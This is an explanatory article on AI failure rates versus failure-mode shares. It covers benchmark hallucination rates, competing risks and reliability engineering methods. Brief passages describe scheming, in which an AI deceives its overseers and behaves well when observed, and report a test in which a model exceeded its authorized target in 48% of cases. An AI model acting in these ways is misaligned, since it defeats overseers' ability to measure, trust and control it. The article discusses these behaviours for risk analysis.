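# How often AI systems fail and how they fail: failure rates, failure-mode shares and the ranking of AI risks

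## Two questions about failure: how often, and in what way

A system's failure rate is the number of times it fails for a given amount of use. Engineers have long quoted failure rates for pumps and aircraft engines, and researchers now quote them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from chatbots to driverless cars. Most systems can fail in more than one way, and the fraction of failures that happen in a particular way is called its *mode share*. Mode share doesn't measure how often a system fails. For example, brakes could account for 80% of a car model's breakdowns whether the cars break down every week or once in thirty years.

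Arguments about which AI risks deserve the most attention draw on both failure rates and the shares of different failure modes. Published figures often have names that could describe either, as with a well-known measurement of language models.

### What a 59% hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, tests their factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools, or decline to answer (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The results include a "hallucination rate", a hallucination being a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* had put the rate at 11% for Google's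 Gemini 4 Carbon.

It is natural to conclude that one model gets 59 questions in 100 wrong and the other gets 11 wrong. Neither does. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model missed, where "missed" covers everything short of a correct answer. To find how often a model gives a wrong answer over all questions, one has to multiply by the fraction of questions it missed:

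wrong answers, of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5 in every 100 questions overall (0.42 × 0.11 ≈ 0.046).

The benchmark's net score can be used to check this result. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses a point for an incorrect one and gets zero for abstaining (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so accuracy minus net score is the percentage of wrong answers. Carbon's accuracy was 58% and its net score was 54, which gives 4%, the same result within rounding. When the accuracy figure is missing, it can be calculated from the net score and the hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% at its maximum effort setting, which implies an accuracy of about 65%.

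Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 had reached 66% at one of its settings, so Astra's accuracy should be at least about that high, and it should have answered at most about 20% of all questions wrong.

| Model | Correct | Missed | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 52% | 4% | about 2% |
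| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 42% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% (computed) | about 35% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | at least about 66% (inferred) | at most about 34% | 59% | at most about 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 32% | about 69% (computed) | about 22% |

The conversion mostly preserves the order of the models. Argon and Carbon, both from Google, still give the fewest wrong answers and Fable 5.1 the most. The order of Astra and Opus 5.5 is uncertain, because Astra would give fewer wrong answers if its accuracy were above about 71%. To overtake Carbon, Astra would need an accuracy of about 92%, while the highest on the list before its release was 68%. The conversion changes the size of the figures much more than their order. Astra gives at most 20 wrong answers in 100, a third of what a hasty reader might infer from the headline figure.

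If every missed question counts as a failure, whether the model guessed or abstained, the ranking of the four models with a known or computable accuracy reverses. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but misses the most questions. Fable 5.1 misses the fewest, though most of its misses are wrong guesses rather than abstentions. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and in an earlier round of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

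Summaries of the benchmark tend to leave out the denominator of the hallucination rate. The headline by Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, described Carbon as "the least likely to hallucinate", although Argon was lower by either measure. Artificial Analysis' own wording can mislead too. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stated that this earlier OpenAI model "hallucinates half as much", based on a fall in the rate from 92% to 51%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions would have fallen in that proportion only if accuracy had stayed the same. The same caution applies to the later rise from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model missed just under 30% of the questions and the older one missed 35%, the two gave wrong answers equally often.

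### Definitions and the basic identity

A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can fail. If failure on AA-Omniscience means not getting a question fully right, the benchmark's formula includes three modes: a wrong answer, a partial answer and no attempt.

The *failure rate*, also called the base rate of failure, is the number of failures divided by the exposure. *Exposure* is the amount of use, time or opportunity in which a failure could have happened. For a benchmark it is the set of questions, for a car it may be miles driven, and for a power plant it may be hours of operation. A failure rate can change because the exposure changed, even if the system is the same. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of its test, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models then scored lower, and the firm attributed the drop to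 the new question set.

The mode share is the fraction of failures that belong to one mode. All the shares together form the *conditional failure distribution*, and they add up to 100% provided that each failure belongs to exactly one mode. The *mode rate* is how often one particular mode occurs per unit of exposure. A single identity connects the three quantities:

P(mode k) = P(failure) × P(mode k given failure)

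The mode rate equals the failure rate times the mode share. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it needs no assumption about how the system works, but the failure rate and mode share must use the same definition of failure and the same exposure. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the failure rate is 42% and wrong answers make up 11% of failures, so the mode rate for wrong answers is 4.6%. The "hallucination rate" of AA-Omniscience is a mode share.

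Every share also depends on a *conditioning event*, which is what one assumes has happened before computing the share. For the hallucination rate, the event is that the model missed the question. Someone who has just received an answer from Carbon would want to condition on the model having answered. Leaving partial answers aside, Carbon answered about 62.6% of the questions and was wrong on 4.6%, so about 7% of its answers were wrong. The same wrong answers make up 11% of missed questions, 7% of answered questions and 5% of all questions. All three figures are correct, but it is worthless to compare one model's wrong answers as a share of missed questions with another's as a share of all questions.

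*Severity* is the size of the harm when a failure occurs. It enters because modes differ in how much damage they do. If severity stands for the average harm from one failure of a given mode, then

expected harm per unit of exposure = sum over all modes of (mode rate × severity)

The net score of AA-Omniscience uses a simple severity scale, deducting one point for a wrong answer and none for an abstention. Fable 5.1 beats Carbon by 68 to 58 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon wins by 54 to 46 with the one-point penalty. The two models tie when the penalty is a little over half of what a correct answer earns. A hospital could reasonably set the penalty higher than that, and a pub quiz team lower.

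### From 100 failures to 12

A hypothetical system fails 100 times per million uses. Ninety of these failures are random, meaning they come and go when someone repeats the task, and 10 are systematic, meaning they happen every time. (The "hot mess" study of AI errors uses a similar split.) After the developers improve the system, it fails 12 times per million uses, with 4 random failures and 8 systematic ones.

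| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, per million uses | 100 | 12 | −88% |
| Random failures, per million uses | 90 | 4 | −96% |
| Systematic failures, per million uses | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Systematic share of failures | 10% | 67% | more than six times as high |

The systematic share has risen from 10% to 67%, even though systematic failures have become rarer. A share is one mode's rate divided by the sum of all modes' rates, so it rises when that mode becomes more common or when the other modes become less common. In this example, the developers reduced both kinds of failure, but they reduced random failures much faster.

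Someone who saw only the shares could not tell this history from a worse one. Suppose the improved system had failed 30 times per million uses, with 10 random and 20 systematic failures. The systematic share would again be 67%, but the systematic rate would have doubled. When the final share is two thirds, the systematic rate has fallen from its original 10 per million if total failures are below 15 per million, and risen if they are above 15.

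A less common type of failure can cause most of the harm if it is more severe. If a random failure does 1 unit of harm and a systematic one does 20, the original system causes 290 units of harm per million uses, 200 of them from systematic failures. The improved system causes 164 units, 160 of them from systematic failures. Expected harm per use therefore falls by only 43%, while the failure rate falls by 88%.

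Growth in use can also cancel part of the improvement. If the original system handled a million uses a day and the improved one handles two million, random failures fall from 90 to 8 a day, but systematic failures rise from 10 to 16. Systematic failures may then affect more people even though each use is safer. A user deciding whether to rely on the system needs the failure rate, while an agency that has to deal with the victims needs the number of failures.

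### Why AI safety needs both

People who work on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, need failure rates to judge how much protection a system requires and whether anyone should deploy it at all. They need mode shares because a protection that works against one mode may do nothing against another. Suppose a developer runs the original system from the example three times on every task and accepts the majority answer. If the random failures are independent, two or more runs will fail randomly on fewer than 1 task in 40 million, so this method removes nearly all of the 90 random failures per million. The 10 systematic failures per million remain, because all three runs fail together. The developer could not have predicted this result from the total of 100 failures per million alone.

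There are almost no records of the most serious harms to calculate failure rates or failure-mode shares from, so researchers reason from *threat models*. A threat model describes how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, and it usually names the conditions that would have to hold for that to happen. One threat model describes *scheming*, in which an AI deliberately deceives its overseers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.

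Statements about scheming can concern either quantity, and the two are easy to mix up. Suppose two researchers both believe that scheming would cause 60% of AI catastrophes. This is a mode share, conditional on a catastrophe happening. If the first researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the second puts it at 20%, their estimates for a catastrophe caused by scheming are 0.6% and 12%, a twentyfold difference despite their agreement on the mode share. People can also agree on the overall danger but disagree about where it comes from, and so want to fund different work.

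Tests of AI models add another kind of conditioning, on the situation the model faces. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond the target it is authorized to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The 48% is the rate of one failure mode given this kind of task. It differs from a mode share, which is conditional on a failure, and from a rate over ordinary use, which also depends on how often users give the model such tasks. If one task in 10,000 were of this kind, and the model behaved in use as it did in the test, the mode rate would be 48 per million tasks. If one in 100 were, it would be 4,800 per million.

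Scheming is harder to measure than random error. A model that was deceiving its overseers would have reason to behave well whenever it thought it was being observed, and if it did, its failures would be missing from developers' estimates of how often it fails. So a low measured failure rate is good evidence that random errors are rare, but much weaker evidence that scheming is rare.

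## What the breakdown of failures can and cannot say about priorities

A developer with limited time has to choose which failures to work on, and an overall score is little help. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that 75% accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how a model fails in the other 25% of cases. (An LLM is a large language model, and in agentic use it carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser.) So developers sort failures by mode. Starting with the mode that has the largest share is sometimes right, but it can go wrong in a few predictable ways.

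### Ranking modes within one system

For one system over one period, the rate of each failure mode is its share of failures multiplied by the overall failure rate. If the system fails 100 times per million uses, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become rates of 60, 30 and 10 per million. If it fails 5 times per million, they become 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The modes rank in the same order either way, so a developer who only wants to know which mode is most common can use the shares without measuring the failure rate.

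*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios for AI agents, identifies the main cause of unsafe behavior in 170 test episodes. The cause was weak reasoning about authority in 48 episodes, susceptibility to pressure from an attacker in 40 and misreading of the context in 29. These three and one other cause account for 84.1% of the episodes. The gap between 48 and 40 could be due to chance in a sample of this size, so the top two causes could easily swap places if the study were repeated.

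The 170 episodes also come from 12 different models, and pooling them can hide how any one developer's model fails. Suppose one model contributes 80 failures, 10% of them from weak reasoning about authority, and another contributes 20 failures, 90% of them from that cause. The pooled share is 26%, which is far from either model's own share.

When a comparison covers two models, or one model at two dates, the failure rates can differ, so a mode's share of failures doesn't show where that mode is more common. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, sorted by type 31 failed runs of GPT-4 1106, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 32 failed runs of another model. The researchers chose these sample sizes, so they don't show how often either model failed. A mode can become rarer while its share rises, as in the earlier example of a system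 that improved from 100 failures to 12, if the share grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks.

METR's researchers observed that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that didn't work. This kind of conclusion is fairly safe when models are also failing less often, because a failure mode whose share falls along with the overall failure rate must be getting rarer. Small samples still make the size of the change uncertain. If 8 of 31 failures belong to a mode, its true share could plausibly be from about 14% to 43%.

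Comparing AI risks with other kinds of risk also requires failure rates. Suppose invented drug names make up 70% of the failures of a hospital's AI note-taker, while mislabelled samples make up 5% of the failures of its blood laboratory. If the note-taker fails for 1 patient in 10,000 and the laboratory for 1 in 100, invented drug names affect 0.7 patients in 10,000 and mislabelled samples affect 5. The hospital should address mislabelling first, unless an invented drug name does more than about seven times as much harm as a mislabelled sample.

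People who study existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, often ignore severity when comparing them. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that such risks can be compared by their contribution to the total because they are assumed to differ only in probability. This is reasonable when every outcome is about as bad as an outcome can be, but not for ordinary AI failures, which might include both a misspelled name and a deleted database.

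### How failure modes compete

Even precise rates for each of a system's failure modes don't show a developer how much better the system would be without a given mode. Statisticians study this problem as *competing risks*. Risks compete when the first failure ends the observation, so nobody sees when the other modes would have caused a failure.

*Competing Risks* (Rodríguez, 2001) gives the example of women who start using an intrauterine device. They may stop because of an accidental pregnancy, because the device is expelled, or because a doctor removes it for medical or personal reasons. Researchers can estimate how a woman's characteristics affect the rate of expulsion. But Rodríguez calls the question of how long women would use the device if it were never expelled "essentially intractable" without a strong assumption about how the risks are related.

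The basic quantity in this field is the *cause-specific hazard*. For mode k it is the rate at which that mode strikes at time t, counted only among the systems that have not yet failed:

hazard of mode k at time t = P(failure by mode k in the next instant, given no failure before t) / length of the instant

Each failure has exactly one mode, so the hazards of all the modes add up to the overall hazard. The share of mode k among failures at time t is therefore

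share of mode k = hazard of mode k / sum of the hazards of all modes

This is the identity from the previous section applied to a single moment. If slips occur at a rate of 0.09 per hour and systematic errors at 0.01 per hour, systematic errors are 10% of the failures at that moment. But hazards can change over time, and the shares change with them unless all the hazards change in proportion. *A non-parametric test for testing independence between time to failure and cause* (2021) states that the time of a failure is independent of its cause if and only if the cause-specific hazards are proportional.

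A breakdown of AI agents' failures on short tasks may not hold for long ones. In the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* episodes, the first unsafe step came within the agent's first two turns in 93 of 170 cases. If some causes tend to act early and others late, the same agents would produce a different breakdown in longer episodes.

Researchers disagree about how an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at a given point if it has not already failed, changes during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that each agent has a constant hazard for every minute a human would need to do the task. If so, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found them to be between a quarter and a sixth as long, which fits a hazard that falls during the task. Ord has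 since given up the constant hazard, and concluded in 2026 that hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on".

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across many tasks cannot establish that an agent's hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 2 per hour on half of its tasks and 0.2 per hour on the other half. Averaged over the tasks still running, the hazard starts at 1.1 per hour and drops below 0.5 by the end of the first hour, because by then the agent has failed most of the hard tasks and those that remain are mostly easy. A breakdown by failure mode has the same weakness, since a mode that is common on hard tasks will look like one that occurs early.

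### Tsiatis's theorem

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 100 of them. In 60 of the failures it loses track of its instructions, and in the other 40 it lacks a permission it needs. If the developer stops the agent from losing track, how many failures will remain?

Fixing the more common failure mode would leave 40 of the 100 failures if every rescued task then succeeded, but all 100 if every rescued task ran into a missing permission a few steps later. If the two modes are independent, a little over 40 would remain. The log of failures before the fix is the same in all three cases, with 60% from the more common mode and 40% from missing permissions.

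Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that no amount of data on the time and cause of failure can settle the question. He considers laboratory animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential survival time for every cause, the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. The animal dies at the smallest of these times, and the experimenter sees only that age and the cause of death.

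The *crude* survival function of a cause is the probability that the animal lives past age t and then dies of that cause, with all the causes present. Experimenters can estimate it directly. The *net* survival function is the probability that the animal would live past age t if that cause were the only one. Predicting what happens after the other causes are removed requires the net function.

Tsiatis first shows how to get from the full model to the data. Let H(t1, ..., tk) be the probability that the potential survival time for cause 1 exceeds t1, the time for cause 2 exceeds t2, and so on. The crude functions depend only on the slopes of H at points where t1, ..., tk are all equal. The net functions depend on H at points where all but one of them are zero, and experimenters have no observations there.

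He then works backwards from the data. For any set of crude functions Q1, ..., Qk, he constructs net functions that reproduce them exactly under the assumption that the causes are independent:

net survival for cause i = exp( integral from 0 to t of Qi′(x) / [Q1(x) + ... + Qk(x)] dx )

The quantity inside the integral is the negative of the cause-specific hazard. The construction always works, so a model with independent causes will fit the records perfectly even when the real causes are closely linked. Tsiatis concluded that a good fit does not confirm that the causes are independent.

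His example has two causes of death and the joint function

H(t1, t2) = exp(−0.1·t1 − 0.2·t2 − 0.02·t1·t2)

where the last coefficient is one of the values he tried for the link between the causes. If the second cause disappeared, 45% of the animals would live past age 8 (exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45). With both causes present, the hazard of the first is 0.1 + 0.02t. An analyst who assumed independence would add up that hazard over time and get exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 24% at age 8. The calculation is faultless and the records are complete, but the answer is about half what it should be.

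Bedford and Meilijson state the same result for a machine with two failure modes in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*. They credit Peterson with the tightest limits the data can provide without further assumptions. In the agent example, those limits are 40 and 100 remaining failures. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) calls such limits "wide and uninformative" and adds that assumptions strong enough to narrow them cannot be tested.

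Additional variables can partly solve this problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on each individual's characteristics overturn the negative result. A researcher might, for example, use a variable assumed to affect only one failure mode. Rodríguez objects that nobody can check this assumption from the same records. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) distinguishes whether an assumption yields a single answer from whether data could refute it. No data can refute an assumption that yields a single answer for every possible dataset, and a refutable assumption may still leave several answers possible. So an assumption that passes a test does not necessarily settle how much a fix would achieve.

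### What happens when a cause goes away

Medicine faces this problem in practice because governments want to know which diseases to fight. The usual method estimates how much longer people would live if nobody died of a given disease, assuming that those saved would have an average risk of dying from each other cause. Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues (1999) doubted that assumption in *Gains in life expectancy after elimination of major causes of death*. Many people who die of heart disease have smoked, and smoking also raises the risk of lung cancer and chronic lung disease.

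Researchers checked 5,975 Dutch death certificates from 1990 for other long-lasting conditions that could have killed the person later. They found 2,762, or about 46 per 100 deaths. These conditions were less common among people who had died of cancer than among those who had died of heart and circulatory disease or respiratory disease. The researchers then adjusted the estimates for the other diseases relative to cancer.

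| Disease eliminated | Men: usual method | Men: adjusted | Women: usual method | Women: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.83 years | 3.83 years | 3.38 years | 3.38 years |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 4.93 years | 4.02 years | 4.52 years | 3.37 years |
| Respiratory disease | 0.82 years | 0.41 years | 0.57 years | 0.28 years |

By the usual method, eliminating heart and circulatory disease adds over a year more of life than eliminating cancer. After the adjustment, the two gains are about equal. The cancer figures stay the same because the researchers used cancer as the reference point, so the table corrects the comparison between diseases but leaves the absolute gains uncertain. Death certificates also record a person's other conditions imperfectly. Still, the information they contained beyond the time and cause of death was enough to remove a large apparent difference.

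The result also depends on the method of prevention. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* discusses a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, he would have avoided the cancer and also lowered his risk of heart disease and other cancers. If chemotherapy had cured the cancer, those other risks would have remained, and he might have gained much less time.

A measure against one cause may also reduce deaths from others. *Measles vaccines and non-specific effects on mortality or morbidity* reports that observational studies in low-income countries in the late 1970s found that deaths among children vaccinated against measles had fallen by more than the expected reduction in measles deaths. This led to the hypothesis that the vaccine also protects against other causes of death. But in later trials, a high-dose version of the vaccine increased long-term mortality,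 especially among girls, and immunisation programmes withdrew it in 1992.

AI developers have an advantage over doctors here because they can run the same task again. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for teams of AI agents, guesses which step or agent caused a failure, edits the run at that step, for instance by correcting one agent's instructions, and replays the task to see whether the outcome changes. If the developer in the earlier example did this for the 60 runs in which the agent lost track, they could see directly from how many then succeeded whether missing permissions would have made those runs fail anyway. Tsiatis's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns records of runs in which nobody intervened.

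If the original failure was a random slip, the task might well succeed on replay without any edit, so the developer also needs replays with nothing changed. Some tasks are also hard to replay. *CausalFlow* (2026), which also tests repairs to failed runs, executes the repaired run again for coding and mathematics problems. For web browsing, it has a language model predict how the altered run would have turned out, so the result again depends on an assumption about what would have happened next.

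### From any failure to catastrophic failure

Most breakdowns give each failure mode's share of all failures. Someone who is mainly worried about catastrophes needs each mode's share of catastrophes, which can be very different.

Imagine a hypothetical system in which 95% of failures are random slips and 5% are systematic errors. One in a million slips causes a catastrophe, compared with one in a thousand systematic errors, perhaps because a systematic error repeats across many users before anyone notices. Out of a billion failures, the 950 million slips would cause 950 catastrophes and the 50 million systematic errors would cause 50,000, about 98% of the total.

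The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

share of mode k among catastrophes = (share of mode k × its chance of turning catastrophic) / sum of the same product over all modes

Slips are 19 times as common as systematic errors, but a systematic error is 1,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, so systematic errors cause about 53 times as many catastrophes (1,000 / 19). Eliminating every slip would cut failures by 95% but catastrophes by 2%, while eliminating half of the systematic errors would cut failures by 2.5% and catastrophes by 49%.

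The 98% figure depends heavily on how likely each kind of failure is to turn catastrophic, which an ordinary breakdown of failures doesn't include. If systematic errors turned catastrophic once in 50,000 times, they would cause only about half of all catastrophes, while still making up 5% of failures. Such small chances are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that slips turn catastrophic no more than once in a million times, a developer would have to examine about three million slips without finding a catastrophe.

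### The value of one more unit of effort

Setting priorities requires combining how often each failure mode occurs with how bad it is and how easily people can reduce it. The *marginal value* of work on a failure mode is how much one more unit of effort, such as a month of an engineer's time, would reduce expected harm.

In the simplest case, each failure mode does its harm separately, so the expected harm from one use is each mode's rate times its severity, summed over all modes.

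Suppose a unit of effort on mode k reduces the rate of that mode by some proportion and leaves the other modes alone. Only one term in the sum changes, and the harm falls by

marginal value = failure rate × mode share × proportional reduction × severity

The missing permissions and the Dutch death certificates give reason to doubt the assumption that fixing one failure mode leaves the others unchanged. The formula overstates the benefit of a fix that exposes another mode, and understates it when the fix also reduces other modes.

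In the example of slips and systematic errors, suppose the system fails 100 times per million uses, which means about 5 catastrophes per billion uses. Suppose also that a month of work on slips, perhaps spent on more careful checking of outputs, removes 40% of them, while a month of work on systematic errors removes only 5%.

| | Slips | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures | 95% | 5% |
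| Chance of turning catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reduction from a month of work | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophes prevented, per billion uses | 0.038 | 0.25 |

The month spent on systematic errors prevents over six times as many catastrophes, although systematic errors are rarer and harder to reduce. Spending the month on them would remain the better choice as long as it removed more than about 0.8% of systematic errors.

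Counting ordinary harm can reverse this result. Suppose every failure costs $1 in lost time, on top of whatever a catastrophe costs. The month spent on slips then prevents more total harm than the month spent on systematic errors, unless a catastrophe costs more than about $180,000. Developers of a photo-sorting app and developers of power grid software could therefore reasonably make different choices from the same table.

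The failure rate does not affect the choice between the two modes. If the system failed 12 times per million uses instead of 100, both values in the last row would fall by 88% and their ratio would stay the same. The failure rate does matter if the developer is also deciding whether to spend the month on this system or a different one.

The formula includes the mode share because it assumes that a unit of effort reduces a mode's failures by a given percentage. Some work instead prevents a fixed number of failures. A new check might prevent 3 failures per million uses whether the mode causes 5 or 50 per million. The value of the check is then 3 per million times the severity, and the mode share only limits how many failures the check could prevent. A large share leaves more room for improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the next unit of effort will achieve more.

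### Dangers that must all be survived

Adding up harms makes sense when a second failure does extra damage after the first. It makes less sense for extinction, which can only happen once. If humanity must survive two independent dangers, the overall chance of survival is a product:

chance of surviving both = chance of surviving A × chance of surviving B

When people must survive both danger A and danger B, the value of work on A depends on the chance of surviving B. If the work raises the chance of surviving A by one percentage point, the overall chance of survival rises by one point multiplied by the chance of surviving B. If that chance is 30%, the overall gain is only 0.3 points, because progress on A makes no difference to the outcome if B is not survived. This matters in some disputes about AI research, where one danger comes early and another late.

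Engineers use the same formula for a machine that needs all its parts to work. Rausand's *Component Importance* describes a measure, introduced by Birnbaum in 1969, of how much a system's reliability rises for a small gain in the reliability of one part. For a machine that needs two parts, the measure for each part equals the reliability of the other. The weaker part therefore has the higher measure, and the engineer should improve it first.

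The advice reverses for backups, where the system works as long as either part does. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of an AI's dangerous actions and another independently catches 50%, so that 5% get past both. Improving the better monitor by one percentage point reduces that to 4.5%, because the weaker monitor would have missed half of the additional actions caught. The same improvement to the weaker monitor reduces it only to 4.9%. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure in this form assumes independent parts, so it doesn't hold when a common cause can disable several at once.

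*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how to divide a budget among several dangers that humanity must survive. In one example, the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first by 5 percentage points, to 9%, gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the second by 40 points, to 80%, gives only a 3.2% chance (4% × 80%).

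Their rule divides the current chance of surviving each danger by the number of percentage points that the whole budget would add to it. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending on that danger raises its ratio, and once it reaches the ratio of the next danger, the money should go to both. If the two improvements in the example each cost the whole budget, the ratios are 0.8 (4/5) and 1 (40/40). The best plan then spends 60% of the budget on the first danger and 40% on the second, which raises the chance of surviving both to 3.9%, higher than if everything were spent on either one. The rule assumes that each dollar spent on a given danger adds the same number of percentage points, which Elga and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

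They also tested whether people make such choices well. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three dangers. On average, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers with the lowest chances of survival, although they did respond to how much the money would achieve. In a second experiment, the researchers described the same choices in terms of survival and told some participants by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. Neither change improved their decisions. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't show whether policymakers would do better.

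The product rule matters more when the dangers are large. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared one danger with a 90% chance of survival and another with a 99% chance. Raising the first chance slightly is worth only 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. When every danger is small, the chance that at least one strikes is close to the sum of their separate chances, so the simpler formula for harms that add up gives nearly the same priorities. People who think a catastrophe is likely therefore have more reason to care about the order and combination of dangers.

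### When shares are enough

A breakdown of failures can be enough to set priorities when the only question is which failure mode to work on next. The most common mode is the one to start with, whatever the failure rate, if the modes belong to the same system over the same period, each does about the same harm when it occurs, and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each mode. The same amount of effort must also reduce any mode by the same proportion without changing the others, and the breakdown must cover the kind of failures that people want to prevent.

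Small departures from these conditions don't matter when the shares are far apart. If one mode causes 60% of failures and another causes 3%, work on the rarer mode is worth more only if severity and ease of reduction together favour it by a factor of more than 20. That is unlikely for two kinds of typing error, but in the example above, the chance of catastrophe differed between slips and systematic errors by a factor of 1,000, which was easily enough to outweigh the difference in their shares.

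## How reliability engineers keep the two quantities apart

Engineers often have to estimate how a machine will fail before anyone has built it. A new aircraft has no record of breakdowns, but its pumps, relays and transistors have long records in other machines. Reliability engineers look up how often each part fails and what share of its failures are of each kind, then multiply the two to get the rate of each kind of failure.

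### Criticality analysis

The 1980 revision of the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1629* describes a standard version of this calculation, called *failure mode, effects and criticality analysis*. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, trace what each failure would do to the whole system, and assign each failure to one of four severity categories. These range from Category I, which covers death or the loss of an entire aircraft, ship or tank, to Category IV, which covers failures that only require an unscheduled repair.

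They then calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

criticality = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t is the number of hours it operates during a mission, and α is the mode share. Their product is the expected number of failures of that mode per mission. The last factor, β, is the probability that such a failure leads to a loss in the stated severity category.

The standard gives the example of an electronic part with a base rate of 0.1 failures per million hours. Adjustments for application, environment and quality multiply this by 72, mostly because the environment is harsh, to give 7.2 failures per million hours. Two of the part's failure modes are in Category II (severe injury or major damage), with shares of 30% and 20%. For a one-hour mission and a β of 0.5, their criticality numbers are 1.08 and 0.72 per million missions, or 1.80 together. The most common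 failure mode, which accounts for the other 50% of failures, is minor (Category IV), so it is not counted in the Category II total.

The standard advises engineers to use these numbers for ranking and not to rely on their absolute values. One reason is that β is a matter of judgment. If an engineer calls a loss "probable", β can be anything from 0.1 to 1, so two engineers who agree on the word can get results that differ tenfold.

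The Reliability Analysis Center's *CRTA-FMECA*, a guide to the standard, shows how to use β when one failure can have several effects. Suppose a train's brakes fail 0.01 times per million hours, half of these failures lock the brakes, and a mission lasts 20 hours. The brakes lock once in 10 million missions. If locked brakes make the train skid to a stop 90% of the time (β = 0.9) and derail 10% of the time (β = 0.1), the train derails once in 100 million missions. According to the guide, analysts often record only the derailment and forget the skids, which are nine times as common.

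Even this standard mixes up shares and rates in one place. When engineers have no failure rates, they can grade each mode on a scale from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", and "frequent" can mean that the mode's share of the item's overall probability of failure is more than 20%. If a part fails once a century and one mode accounts for a quarter of its failures, that mode occurs once in 400 years but counts as frequent. In a part that fails every day, a mode that accounts for 5% of failures occurs every 20 days but counts as only "occasional". The Reliability Analysis Center calls these levels incorrectly defined, because an engineer without failure rates doesn't know the overall probability either. It also finds the standard's definition of α confusing, because readers could take α for a mode rate.

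### Separate handbooks for rates and shares

Engineers look up failure rates (λ) and mode shares (α) in different books. Quanterion's *NPRD-2016* (2015) lists failure rates, and its companion volume, *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions 2016* (2015), lists mode shares for engineers to multiply by a failure rate. For electronic parts, the military standard refers engineers to the failure-rate handbook MIL-HDBK-217. The handbook's first rates came from a line fitted to field failure data, according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015).

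An engineer can multiply figures from two books only if both count the same failures. The handbook's entry for actuators, which move or control a mechanism, is based on 33 recorded failures. In seven of them, or 21%, the actuator changed position when it shouldn't have. The handbook also gives a second share that excludes failures with unknown causes, failures due to misuse or poor workmanship, and a residual group of rare ones. That leaves 16 failures, and the same seven make up 44% of them. Multiplying 44% by a failure rate that counts every failure would give a rate for this failure mode twice as high as it should be.

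Quanterion similarly warns that, for parts that wear out, engineers may need to remove wear from the mode shares if the source of the failure rate excludes it. The listed shares are also averages over many kinds of equipment, and the shares for a particular device can differ greatly with its age, quality, manufacturing process and environment. So a harsh environment may change the mix of failures as well as their number. The single multiplier of 72 in the military example accounts only for the change in number.

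### What goes wrong when engineers multiply ranks

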